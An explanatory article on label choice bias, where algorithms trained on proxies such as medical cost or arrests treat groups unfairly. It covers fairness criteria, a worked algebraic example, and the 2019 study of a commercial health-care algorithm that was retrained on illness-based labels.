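# Changing the target variable to remedy algorithmic bias

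## What is a target variable, and how can it differ from what is intended?

Algorithmic bias is the unfair treatment of a group of people caused by an organisation's reliance on a computer's predictions. Hospitals use such predictions to choose patients for extra care, lenders to approve loans, and employers to sift applications. One cause of bias is the choice of target variable, which is what the algorithm is trained to predict. An organisation usually wants to know something that no database holds, such as who needs care, so its engineers have the algorithm predict something the database does hold, such as next year's medical bills. If the gap between the two differs from group to group, the algorithm can treat one group unfairly even when its predictions are accurate. The remedy is to retrain the algorithm to predict a different recorded variable that is closer to what its users want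 to know.

These algorithms come from supervised learning, in which a computer works out a rule from past cases with recorded outcomes. A health insurer that wants to predict hospital stays, for example, has records that describe each past patient by a set of inputs (age, diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier visits) and show whether that patient went into hospital the following year. This recorded outcome is the label. During training, the computer searches for the rule whose predictions from the inputs come closest to the labels. For a new patient, only the inputs are available, and the rule turns them into a number called the score. The insurer then uses the scores to make decisions, either by ranking people and selecting those at the top or by setting a threshold and treating people above it differently from those below.

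Training only brings the predictions closer to the label, regardless of the tool's purpose. If the label is hospital stays, the score is a forecast of hospital stays, even if the insurer's staff call it "health risk". Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call algorithms "extremely literal" for this reason in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that build or buy such tools.

### Actual targets, ideal targets and proxies

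The playbook distinguishes an algorithm's *actual target* from its *ideal target*, which people often confuse. The actual target, or label, is the recorded variable that engineers train the algorithm to predict. The ideal target is the outcome or quality that the algorithm's users want it to predict. A *proxy* is a recorded variable that stands in for something nobody has recorded directly. The phrase "target variable" is ambiguous on its own. Engineers mostly use it to mean the column in the dataset, whereas Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use it to mean the outcome that practitioners want to predict, which often nobody has measured well.

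The best-known example is using medical cost as the target variable when the intended quantity is health need. Cost partly reflects need because sick people use medical care, but two equally sick patients will cost different amounts if one gets less care. In the United States, less money goes to Black patients than to equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this partly to barriers such as poor insurance and a lack of reliable transport to a hospital, and partly to doctors recommending less care for Black patients.

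Another example is using arrests as the target variable when the intended outcome is offending. Police databases record arrests, which depend on where officers patrol and whom they stop as well as on who breaks the law. An offence does not lead to an arrest if nobody reports it or if the police choose not to pursue it. Passi and Barocas describe arrests as a racially biased picture of the true incidence of crime.

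Lenders face the same problem with income and creditworthiness. They want to know whether an applicant will repay, but financial datasets record income and not creditworthiness. A person on a modest wage with no debts may well be a safer borrower than a high earner with many debts.

Sometimes the ideal target is vague. Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants personable salespeople. Nobody at the firm can say exactly what "personable" means or how to measure it, so the firm tries to find good employees by predicting their sales figures, which it already monitors.

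A proxy can be crude without being biased. If cost understated need by the same amount for everyone, a ranking by cost would still put patients in the right order. If its errors were random, the ranking would be worse for all groups alike. A proxy is biased when people from different groups with the same recorded value differ, on average, in what the proxy is meant to measure. The literature uses two overlapping terms for this. *Label bias* is systematic error in the recorded outcome, and this error can differ between groups. *Label choice bias* arises when the variable chosen as the actual target departs from the ideal target differently for different groups. The second term is useful because the record itself may contain no mistake. For example, a hospital bill can be correct and still mislead someone who reads it as a measure of illness.

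### Missing the right target and aiming at the wrong one

An algorithm can also treat groups unequally when its target is exactly right. The playbook's example is the pulse oximeter, a small clip that goes on a fingertip. *Pulse Oximeters*, a page by the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, explains that the clip uses light beams to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, without a blood sample. A simple algorithm in the device converts the light measurements into a percentage. The algorithm estimates what doctors want to know, the oxygen in the blood, but its estimates are worse for some patients than for others.

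In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem by comparing oximeter readings with blood tests. They found that the devices missed low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, objects that the 2020 study pooled readings from several makers' devices, so its figure cannot show which devices are accurate.

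A much more careful test, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin et al., 2026), appeared in January 2026. It took five models that the English health service had given patients to use at home and compared 11,018 readings with simultaneous arterial blood measurements from 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units. The researchers measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of inferring it from race. All five devices read too high when oxygen was low, which is the dangerous direction for an error. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, readings above 94% in patients whose true level was 92% or less were up to 35 percentage points more common with darker skin. Martin told the University of Plymouth that "every pulse oximeter is different", but that the bias could lead to late or missed treatment. These results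 show that the bias is real, although the objection about pooling was fair.

The cause of the devices' errors is less settled. Obermeyer and colleagues thought it likely that the developers had fitted the algorithm mostly to White patients, which would make this a familiar problem of unrepresentative data. Later work suggests a physical cause. In an experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment weakens the change in red-light absorption that accompanies a change in oxygen, so the reading moves less than it should. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute the bias to light sources that emit a mixture of wavelengths, and propose single-wavelength ones. If they are right, more data from dark-skinned patients may not be enough and manufacturers will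 have to change the sensor, but under either explanation the target variable can stay the same.

The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 had the opposite problem from the oximeter. It predicted medical costs accurately for Black and White patients alike, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. More data or a better sensor would only have made the cost predictions more accurate, so the label had to change. Obermeyer and colleagues report that, in their experience with dozens of organisations, this kind of bias is far more common than the oximeter kind. This is more a judgement than a count, and most of their examples come from health care. They argue that such cases are likely to go unnoticed because routine checks compare predictions with the target the algorithm was given, and an algorithm with the wrong target can pass them all.

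Measurement errors in one system can also become label bias in another. Sleep clinics grade sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly falters during sleep, partly by counting the disturbances that come with a large enough drop in oxygen, as measured by an oximeter. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study of two large American cohorts. The researchers identified breathing disturbances from airflow, then counted how many met the usual criterion of a 4% drop in oxygen. The proportion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. Scoring by heart rate showed no comparable gap, which suggests that the gap comes from the oximeter rather than from milder disturbances in Black participants. A developer who trained an algorithm to predict the clinics' severity grades would therefore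 be using labels that understate the disorder in Black patients.

### Where the idea came from

"On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", a 1975 essay by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for instance, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for their publications. Training an algorithm is like a much stricter version of this scheme, because a professor may still teach well out of conscience, while a model is fitted only to its label.

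Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward scheme that looks foolish may be a sensible way to do so. Similarly, a mismatch between an algorithm's target and its stated purpose may be deliberate, because an insurer that says it wants to find sick patients may also want to find expensive ones.

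*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014; final version 2016), a law article, responded to the claim that data mining removes human prejudice from decisions. In American law, a rule has a "disparate impact" if it looks neutral but falls harder on a protected group, such as one defined by race or sex. As Passi and Barocas summarise the argument, an employer's choice of target can decide whether a hiring model has such an impact, in three ways. The quality the employer picks may be unevenly distributed between groups, the records may measure it less accurately for one group, or the available inputs may predict it less well for one group. Label bias is a problem of the second kind. In the first case, a target can be perfectly measured and relevant to the job but still exclude more people from one group, so the dispute is about what the employer ought to value.

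Economists approached the problem through measurement. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) pointed out that health data measure both the inputs and the outcome imperfectly, and warned that algorithms could therefore reproduce or even magnify existing errors. Two years later, after six months observing a corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas wrote that the choice of target can be both a source of unfairness and a way to avoid it, and the remedy grows out of the latter idea. In 2021, Mullainathan and Obermeyer borrowed Kerr's title for *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, which argued that bias from mismeasured proxies is distinct from the other mechanisms in the literature and harder to detect. The playbook, from the same year, calls it "label choice bias" and relates it to what other researchers had been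 calling measurement bias.

### Four ways to define fairness

Judging whether an algorithm treats groups unequally requires a standard of equality, and researchers have proposed many. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) is the standard textbook on the subject. Four criteria matter most here, and two of them rely on error rates. The *true positive rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the algorithm selects. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom it selects.

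Suppose a hospital runs a support programme for people likely to need a hospital stay within the year. It screens 1,000 patients from group A, of whom 200 will end up in hospital, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 100 will.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration across groups | People with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group | Of the patients with a score of 60, 30% end up in hospital in group A and 30% in group B |
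| Demographic parity | The algorithm selects each group at the same rate | The programme takes 200 patients from each group |
| Equal opportunity | Each group has the same true positive rate | The programme takes 160 of the 200 future hospital patients in group A and 80 of the 100 in group B |
| Equalized odds | Each group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate | The programme takes those 160 and 80, plus 80 of the 800 patients in group A who will stay out of hospital and 90 of the 900 in group B |

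The criteria can conflict. In the last row, the programme takes 240 patients from group A and 170 from group B, which violates demographic parity. When one group has the outcome more often than the other, a selection can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if it is no better than random at picking people who have the outcome.

Demographic parity is the only one of the four that does not depend on an outcome. The others require a choice of outcome, and changing it from hospital stays to medical bills, or to illness, would change the figures in the table. Obermeyer and colleagues specify the outcome in their definition of bias, which holds that two people with the same score should have the same basic needs, whatever the colour of their skin. This is calibration across groups with the ideal target as the outcome. A developer who checks calibration only against the label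 can miss this bias, because a score can be calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for need.

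## How can an algorithm be accurate and still biased?

A few lines of algebra show how a score can be calibrated for cost and miscalibrated for need. Let Y* be the ideal target, such as illness, and Y the actual target, such as spending. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use the same two symbols. Let R be the score and g a person's group, and suppose that the recorded outcome is a fixed multiple of the intended one within each group:

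Y = k_g × Y*

In the health-care case, k_g is the number of dollars spent per illness in group g. Suppose also that the score is calibrated on Y in both groups, so that people with a score of r have an average Y of r whichever group they belong to. Writing E[ … | … ] for the average of the first quantity among people who fit the description after the bar, this is:

E[Y | R = r, g] = r

Substituting k_g × Y* for Y and dividing both sides by k_g gives:

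E[Y* | R = r, g] = r / k_g

If k_g differs between the groups, people with equal scores have unequal needs on average, and the group with the smaller k_g is needier at every score above zero. This is true of both rough and exact cost forecasts, so predicting costs better will not close the gap. The absolute gap also grows with the score, which is a problem for a programme that selects the highest scorers.

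### A worked example

Suppose spending is $1,000 per illness in group A and $750 in group B. A score of $3,000 then means 3 illnesses in A and 4 in B, and a score of $6,000 means 6 illnesses in A and 8 in B.

Suppose a support programme has six places and ten candidates. Each group has one candidate each with 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 illnesses. The algorithm predicts everyone's spending perfectly, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted spending is $6,000 or more.

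| Illnesses | Spending in group A | Spending in group B | Admitted on predicted spending | Admitted on predicted illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $9,000 | $6,750 | Both | Both |
| 8 | $8,000 | $6,000 | Both | Both |
| 7 | $7,000 | $5,250 | A only | Both |
| 6 | $6,000 | $4,500 | A only | Neither |
| 5 | $5,000 | $3,750 | Neither | Neither |

The programme admits the person in A with 6 illnesses and refuses the person in B with 7, whose predicted spending is $5,250. If the algorithm predicts illnesses instead, a score of 7 means 7 illnesses in either group. When the six places go to the people with the highest scores, the programme admits the person in B instead of the person in A, and the gap disappears.

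Real spending is not a fixed multiple of illness, but it does differ by race. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, their study of the health-care algorithm, that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They concluded that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

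### Errors that differ between groups

The algebra also works without the fixed multiple. If the label Y and the need Y* are in the same units, the label's error is Y minus Y*. When a score is calibrated on Y, the average need of people in a group who score r is r minus their average label error. So at any given score, the gap in need between two groups equals the difference between their average label errors.

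An error common to both groups therefore cancels out. If spending were $750 per illness for everyone, the programme would only have to lower its $6,000 cut-off to fill its places. Random error unrelated to the inputs or to need averages to zero in each group, although it makes the rule harder to learn from a limited number of records.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, work this out for linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs. Let β be the list of weights that regression would find if it could use the true outcome. Then run a second regression that predicts the label's error from the inputs and the true outcome together, and call the weights on the inputs α and the weight on the true outcome γ. Regression on the flawed label gives, in expectation:

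(1 + γ)β + α

If the error is unrelated to both the inputs and the outcome, α and γ are zero and the regression recovers the right weights. If only γ differs from zero, every weight changes by the same factor, which rescales the scores but leaves people in the same order unless γ is −1 or lower. The α term is the main risk to fairness because it can change some weights and not others. For instance, if uninsured people's illnesses tend to go unrecorded, the model gives too low a weight to being uninsured, and groups with less insurance get scores that are too low.

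Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, suggest that social scientists have paid less attention to errors in outcomes than to errors in inputs because they often assume that errors in outcomes are random noise. This assumption is often wrong, and it can hold better in one setting than in another even for the same kind of label, such as arrest records. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. For drug crime, they cite surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. The difference in k_g would therefore be much larger for an algorithm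 trained on drug arrests than for one trained on arrests for violent crime.

A label can be right on average and still cause this bias, as Autor (2025) points out in the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*. In the worked example, average spending across the two groups is $875 per illness. An analyst who used that figure to convert bills into illnesses would count a person with 7 illnesses as having 8 in group A and 6 in group B. These errors cancel across the whole population, but each group's figure is wrong.

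### Why removing group membership does not help

Organisations often leave race or sex out of a model's inputs so that it cannot treat people differently on that basis. Researchers call this *blinding*. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues report that the developers of the algorithm in the 2019 study blinded it to race. Its inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs.

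Hiding group membership from the model fails here because past spending is distorted in the same way as future spending. Suppose that the ten candidates in the worked example are as ill this year as last year and that the model's only input is last year's bill. The person in B with 7 illnesses had a bill of $5,250 last year, so the model predicts $5,250 for this year and the programme refuses them. The model reaches exactly the same decisions as before, even though its input doesn't include anyone's group.

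Adding the number of illnesses as a second input would not help either. Last year's bill divided by the number of illnesses is $1,000 for everyone in A and $750 for everyone in B, so the two inputs together reveal the group. A model that predicts spending as accurately as possible will use that information, because people who received less care per illness last year will probably receive less again.

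Blinding would work in this example if the number of illnesses were the only input. The model would then predict $875 per illness for everyone, and the two people with 7 illnesses would both get a score of $6,125. But it would predict $875 too little spending for the person in A and $875 too much for the person in B. A developer who judged models by how well they predict spending would reject it in favour of the biased one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general theorem about when dropping an input improves predictions of the true outcome, but this is not the same as simply deleting the column for race.

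Adding each person's group to the model's inputs does not solve the problem either, as an experiment with diabetes data shows. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used an American health survey of about 18,000 adults that recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the person with diabetes and the result of a blood test given to all participants. They first trained models on a label that combined the two. The model without race and ethnicity was miscalibrated. Among patients with an estimated risk of 1%, about 1.6% of Asian patients but 0.5% of White patients had diabetes. Including race and ethnicity fixed the miscalibration.

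They then trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, again with race and ethnicity among the inputs. Judged against the combined label, it underestimated the risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The researchers think this is partly because these patients have less access to health care and so are less likely to be diagnosed. With the better label, race helped the model predict diabetes. With diagnoses alone, it only helped the model predict who had been diagnosed, and people whose diabetes doctors had missed were counted as not having it.

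### Why standard tests miss the problem

Developers usually check a model on a *test set*, a portion of the records that they keep out of training. They measure the error by comparing the model's predictions with the labels in these records, and perhaps check calibration for each group. This is a good test of whether the model has merely memorised its training data, but it cannot reveal a mismatched target, because the test labels come from the same database as the training labels and contain the same errors.

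In the notation above, a standard test compares R with Y and does not use Y*. Suppose an engineer has the spending and scores of the ten candidates but no record of their illnesses. The bills in group B run from $3,750 to $6,750. The people in B may be as ill as those in A and receive three-quarters as much care, or they may have a quarter less illness and receive the same care for it. The spending records would be identical in both cases, so the engineer could not determine from them which is true, even with records for many more patients. The engineer needs some other measure of illness to compare with the scores.

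Testing against the label can even favour the worse algorithm. In the worked example, the six people admitted on predicted spending account for $42,750 of spending and 47 illnesses, while the six admitted on predicted illnesses account for $42,000 and 48 illnesses. Anyone who judged the two algorithms by the spending they captured would conclude that changing the target had made the algorithm slightly worse.

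The health-care algorithm passed this kind of test. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues remark that one could call the algorithm unbiased by this measure. Comparing overall averages would not have revealed a problem either. Black patients in the data cost more than White patients on average, $8,442 against $7,540, and had slightly higher scores. But they were also considerably sicker, and the differences in cost and score were too small to reflect that.

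Fairness checks have the same weakness when they rely on the label. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a company that trains a model to predict employees' performance reviews, uses it to screen job applications, and checks it against standard fairness criteria on held-out data. If managers mark some groups down unfairly, the model can still pass, because the reviews used to check it are unfair in the same way. Fawkes and colleagues examined the benchmark datasets that researchers use to develop and compare fairness methods, and found this problem in 69% of those tied to a real decision.

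*Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on applying fairness methods to working systems, notes that researchers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. Guerdan and colleagues similarly complain that studies of how people and algorithms make decisions together routinely score both on "ground truth" labels that may be poor stand-ins for what the human experts are trying to judge.

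Fogliato and colleagues calculated how much label error it would take to overturn a fairness result for COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS passes a test of calibration across Black and White defendants when the outcome is rearrest. The p-value is 0.49, meaning that a calibrated tool would show differences at least this large about half the time by chance. The researchers asked how many White defendants would have to have reoffended without being caught for COMPAS to fail the same test with reoffending as the outcome. For simplicity, they assumed that the records missed no reoffending by Black defendants and included no false arrests.

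Twenty unrecorded reoffenders would be enough to overturn COMPAS's pass on the calibration test if they all had a score of 8 out of 10, where the two groups' rearrest rates already differed most. When the researchers spread the missing cases out, by capping them at 10% of the reoffenders at each score, the number rose only to thirty. Both scenarios place the missing cases where they would damage calibration most, and nobody knows whether the real ones follow this pattern. But the rearrest data can't rule it out, so the original pass is weak evidence that COMPAS is calibrated for reoffending.

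Label error can also make a fair tool look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a second model from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it clearly failed the calibration test because it overestimated White offenders' risk of rearrest. The same model could be calibrated for reoffending if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders in the data had reoffended without being caught, which would be 6.9% of all White reoffenders. In that case, adjusting the model to match the arrest records would introduce a bias.

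## What happened when a health-care algorithm was given a different target?

The most detailed evidence on changing a target comes from the health-care algorithm in the previous sections. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of it by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, appeared in *Science* in October 2019. Outsiders can usually see only a commercial algorithm's results, but this team had its inputs, label and scores, as well as medical records of what happened to the patients afterwards. They could therefore trace the bias to the label, train new models on other labels and compare the results.

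### The programme and its patients

Hospitals and insurers use the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a team of dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so places are scarce. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

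The study covered primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The researchers counted each patient once for every year of data, and Black patients made up 11.9% of the resulting sample. All the patients had insurance, about 71% through commercial insurers and the rest through Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

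The hospital scored its patients every year. It automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them.

### Equal scores but unequal health

The researchers compared the scores with the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure, that each patient had in the year the score was meant to forecast. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black and White patients with equal scores had nearly the same costs, as the previous section showed.

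A count of conditions treats mild and severe illness alike, so the researchers also looked at blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, worse anaemia and higher cholesterol than white patients. Their systolic blood pressure (the upper figure in a reading) was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in death rates and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

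The $1,801 yearly spending gap between Black and White patients with the same number of conditions arose partly because the two groups differed in which conditions they had. The gap shrank to $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure. This pattern would make sense if they tended to receive care later in an illness.

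### The simulation behind the 46.5% figure

Black patients made up 17.7% of the people above the automatic cut-off. To estimate what their share would be without the racial gap in health, the researchers ran a simulation on the hospital's records:

1. Take a White patient above the cut-off and a Black patient below it.
2. Compare how many active chronic conditions they have.
3. If the White patient is healthier, give the place to the Black patient.
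4. Repeat until the next White patient to lose a place would be as sick as the next Black patient to gain one.

By the end, Black patients held 46.5% of the places. The total number of places stayed the same, so 288 of every 1,000 moved from White patients to Black patients.

People often misread this result. It is the proportion of the automatically selected group who are Black, but the paper's abstract describes a rise in "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which sounds like the proportion of Black patients who get into the programme. The simulation also involved no new label and no new model, so 46.5% is not the effect of changing the label. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, makes this mistake when it attributes the rise to "re-labelling the target from cost to a measure of illness".

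### Retraining the algorithm on three labels

To test the effect of changing the label, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Everything else about the training was the same, and none of the models had race as an input. The table gives the share of each outcome that belonged to the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

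| Label | Total costs captured | Avoidable costs captured | Active chronic conditions captured | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model captured the most of the outcome it was trained to predict. Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions reduced the costs captured by about 27% and increased the conditions captured by about 41%. The share of avoidable costs captured barely changed, falling from 18.7% to 18.2%, so the programme would still have reached nearly as much of the spending it had a chance of preventing.

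The researchers describe the three models' performance as "notably similar" and emphasise the change in racial mix, with the Black share of the top group nearly doubling. That increase is not an improvement in itself. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) warn against judging medical algorithms by how often they select each group, because groups can differ in need. By that standard, the better evidence for the new label is that the people it selected were sicker.

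A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compared the same three labels using AEquity, a metric of how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed clearly between Black and White patients, by 0.47, when the label was total costs. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, significant differences remained among lower-risk patients.

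### Why the new label gave 26.7% and not 46.5%

The two figures measure different things. The simulation moved places only from healthier White patients to sicker Black patients. A retrained model ranks everyone again, so White patients who fell below the cut-off when ranked by cost can also gain places. Suppose a White patient with 2 conditions is above the cut-off, while a Black patient with 5 and another White patient with 6 are below it. The simulation would give the first patient's place to the Black patient, whereas a ranking by illness would give it to the White patient with 6 conditions.

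The simulation also used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, while the retrained model had to predict that number from the previous year's data. The starting points differed too, since the 17.7% came from the commercial algorithm, which its manufacturer had trained on national data, and the 14.1% came from the researchers' own cost model. The relevant comparison for the effect of changing the label at this hospital is therefore between 14.1% and 26.7%.

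### The manufacturer's test of a combined label

The researchers first contacted the algorithm's manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients in this dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

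The manufacturer and the researchers then tried replacing the label, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

The worked example in the previous section shows why a combined label can leave some bias behind. If the label is a person's number of illnesses plus their spending in thousands of dollars, each illness adds 2 points in group A and 1.75 in group B. A person in A with 7 illnesses then gets the same score as a person in B with 8. With spending alone as the label, the person in B would need more than 9 illnesses to get the same score. The combined label therefore removes more than half of the difference in illnesses between people with the same score, and giving more weight to illness would remove more of it.

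The 84% figure is strong evidence that the label caused most of the measured bias, since little else changed. It also comes from a far larger and more varied group of patients than the hospital study. But both this test and the retraining experiment used past records and did not alter anyone's care, so they show whom a programme would select but not whether those people would end up healthier. In 2019 the researchers still described releasing an improved algorithm as a goal. They also offered other organisations free help removing bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study.

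### Whether doctors corrected the scores

Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, made the algorithm. As Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company welcomed the finding that its model predicted costs well but called the researchers' conclusions "misleading". It argued that hospitals should treat the score as only one of many pieces of information, the most important being a doctor's knowledge of the patient. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, two senior New York state officials wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019. They told the company to show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, did not discriminate by race, or to stop using it.

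The study's enrolment data provide a test of Optum's defence. The hospital enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and doctors' decisions strongly influenced which patients it chose. The researchers compared these patients with those who would have filled the same number of places under four other rules.

| Rule for filling the places | Black share | Share of all chronic conditions | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
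| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Highest predicted costs | 17.2% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate the correction, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83), and the enrolled patients were no sicker than patients chosen at random would have been. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which clinic a patient attended, so the comparison is not purely a test of doctors' judgement. But it gives little support to the idea that a doctor's review would make up for the wrong label.

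As a compromise, a hospital could keep the cost algorithm and use predicted illness only to choose among patients with similar scores (third row of the table). That alone would have raised the Black share to 26.9%, close to the 29.2% from ranking everyone by predicted illness, and nearly doubled the amount of illness the programme reached.

### Diagnoses as a measure of need

The new label also has a weakness, because it counts only chronic conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients at the hospital were sicker on average than White patients and went to emergency departments more often, but they had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year compared with 4.94). If doctors missed more of their illnesses as a result, the count would understate their need, as cost does.

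*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* shows how medical records can reflect use of care more than illness. In one model of stroke risk, the significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these is relevant to stroke, but people who see doctors often are more likely to have them on record. The diabetes experiment in the previous section found a similar weakness in labels made from diagnoses. Coots and colleagues also warn of this weakness, but they still regard the 2019 case as a sign that choosing the target carefully can fix label bias, at least in some circumstances.

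If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap in health at equal scores would be larger than 4.8 conditions against 3.8, which would strengthen the case against the cost label. But a model that predicts diagnosed conditions would still rank Black patients too low. The 84% reduction in bias would also be less certain, because the manufacturer measured the remaining bias in diagnosed conditions too. Blood tests help because they can reveal high blood sugar whether or not anyone has diagnosed diabetes, but they cover only patients for whom someone ordered a test.

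### Whether cost was the wrong target

The researchers call Optum's choice of cost as the target reasonable, since care management programmes exist partly to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the greatest savings. It was also standard practice. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including Optum's, by how well they predicted costs.

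The researchers mainly object that total cost is a poor guide even to savings. According to the evidence they cite, these programmes do not reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money therefore has good reason to predict avoidable costs, and in the retraining experiment that label also raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%. Avoidable costs still depend on people reaching a hospital, so the access problem affects them too. Using any of the three labels also assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, which is a separate question.

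The programme itself may also have affected the records. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed the case by treating high cost as a test for high medical need. In the whole population, this test wrongly flagged 37% of patients without high need and missed 38% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, it wrongly flagged 64% and missed only 13%. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that closer supervision raised enrolled patients' costs beyond what their illnesses required. Another possible reason is that the hospital chose many of these patients for their high predicted costs. The effect on the study's main findings is probably small because few patients were enrolled. Leaving them out changes the overall error rates by no more than one percentage point.

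Other researchers, including Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, have reused the study's data to examine which inputs a model should have and how to choose between competing targets.

### Evidence from other patients

Two other tests of whether predicting costs causes the same bias elsewhere had differing results. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) used a survey representative of the American population outside institutions to train a model to predict who would be in the top tenth of spending the following year. The model selected 10.7% of White people and 6.8% of Black people. The White people it selected had an average of 4.89 chronic conditions, compared with 5.18 for the Black people it selected.

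This gap is in the same direction as the one in the hospital study, but it is 6% rather than 26%. The gap based on actual spending also varied from year to year. Among people in the top tenth of actual spending, Black people had 3.8 conditions on average and White people had 3.5 in one group of respondents, compared with 3.74 and 3.69 in the group that started a year earlier. The survey therefore supports the mechanism but not the size of the effect.

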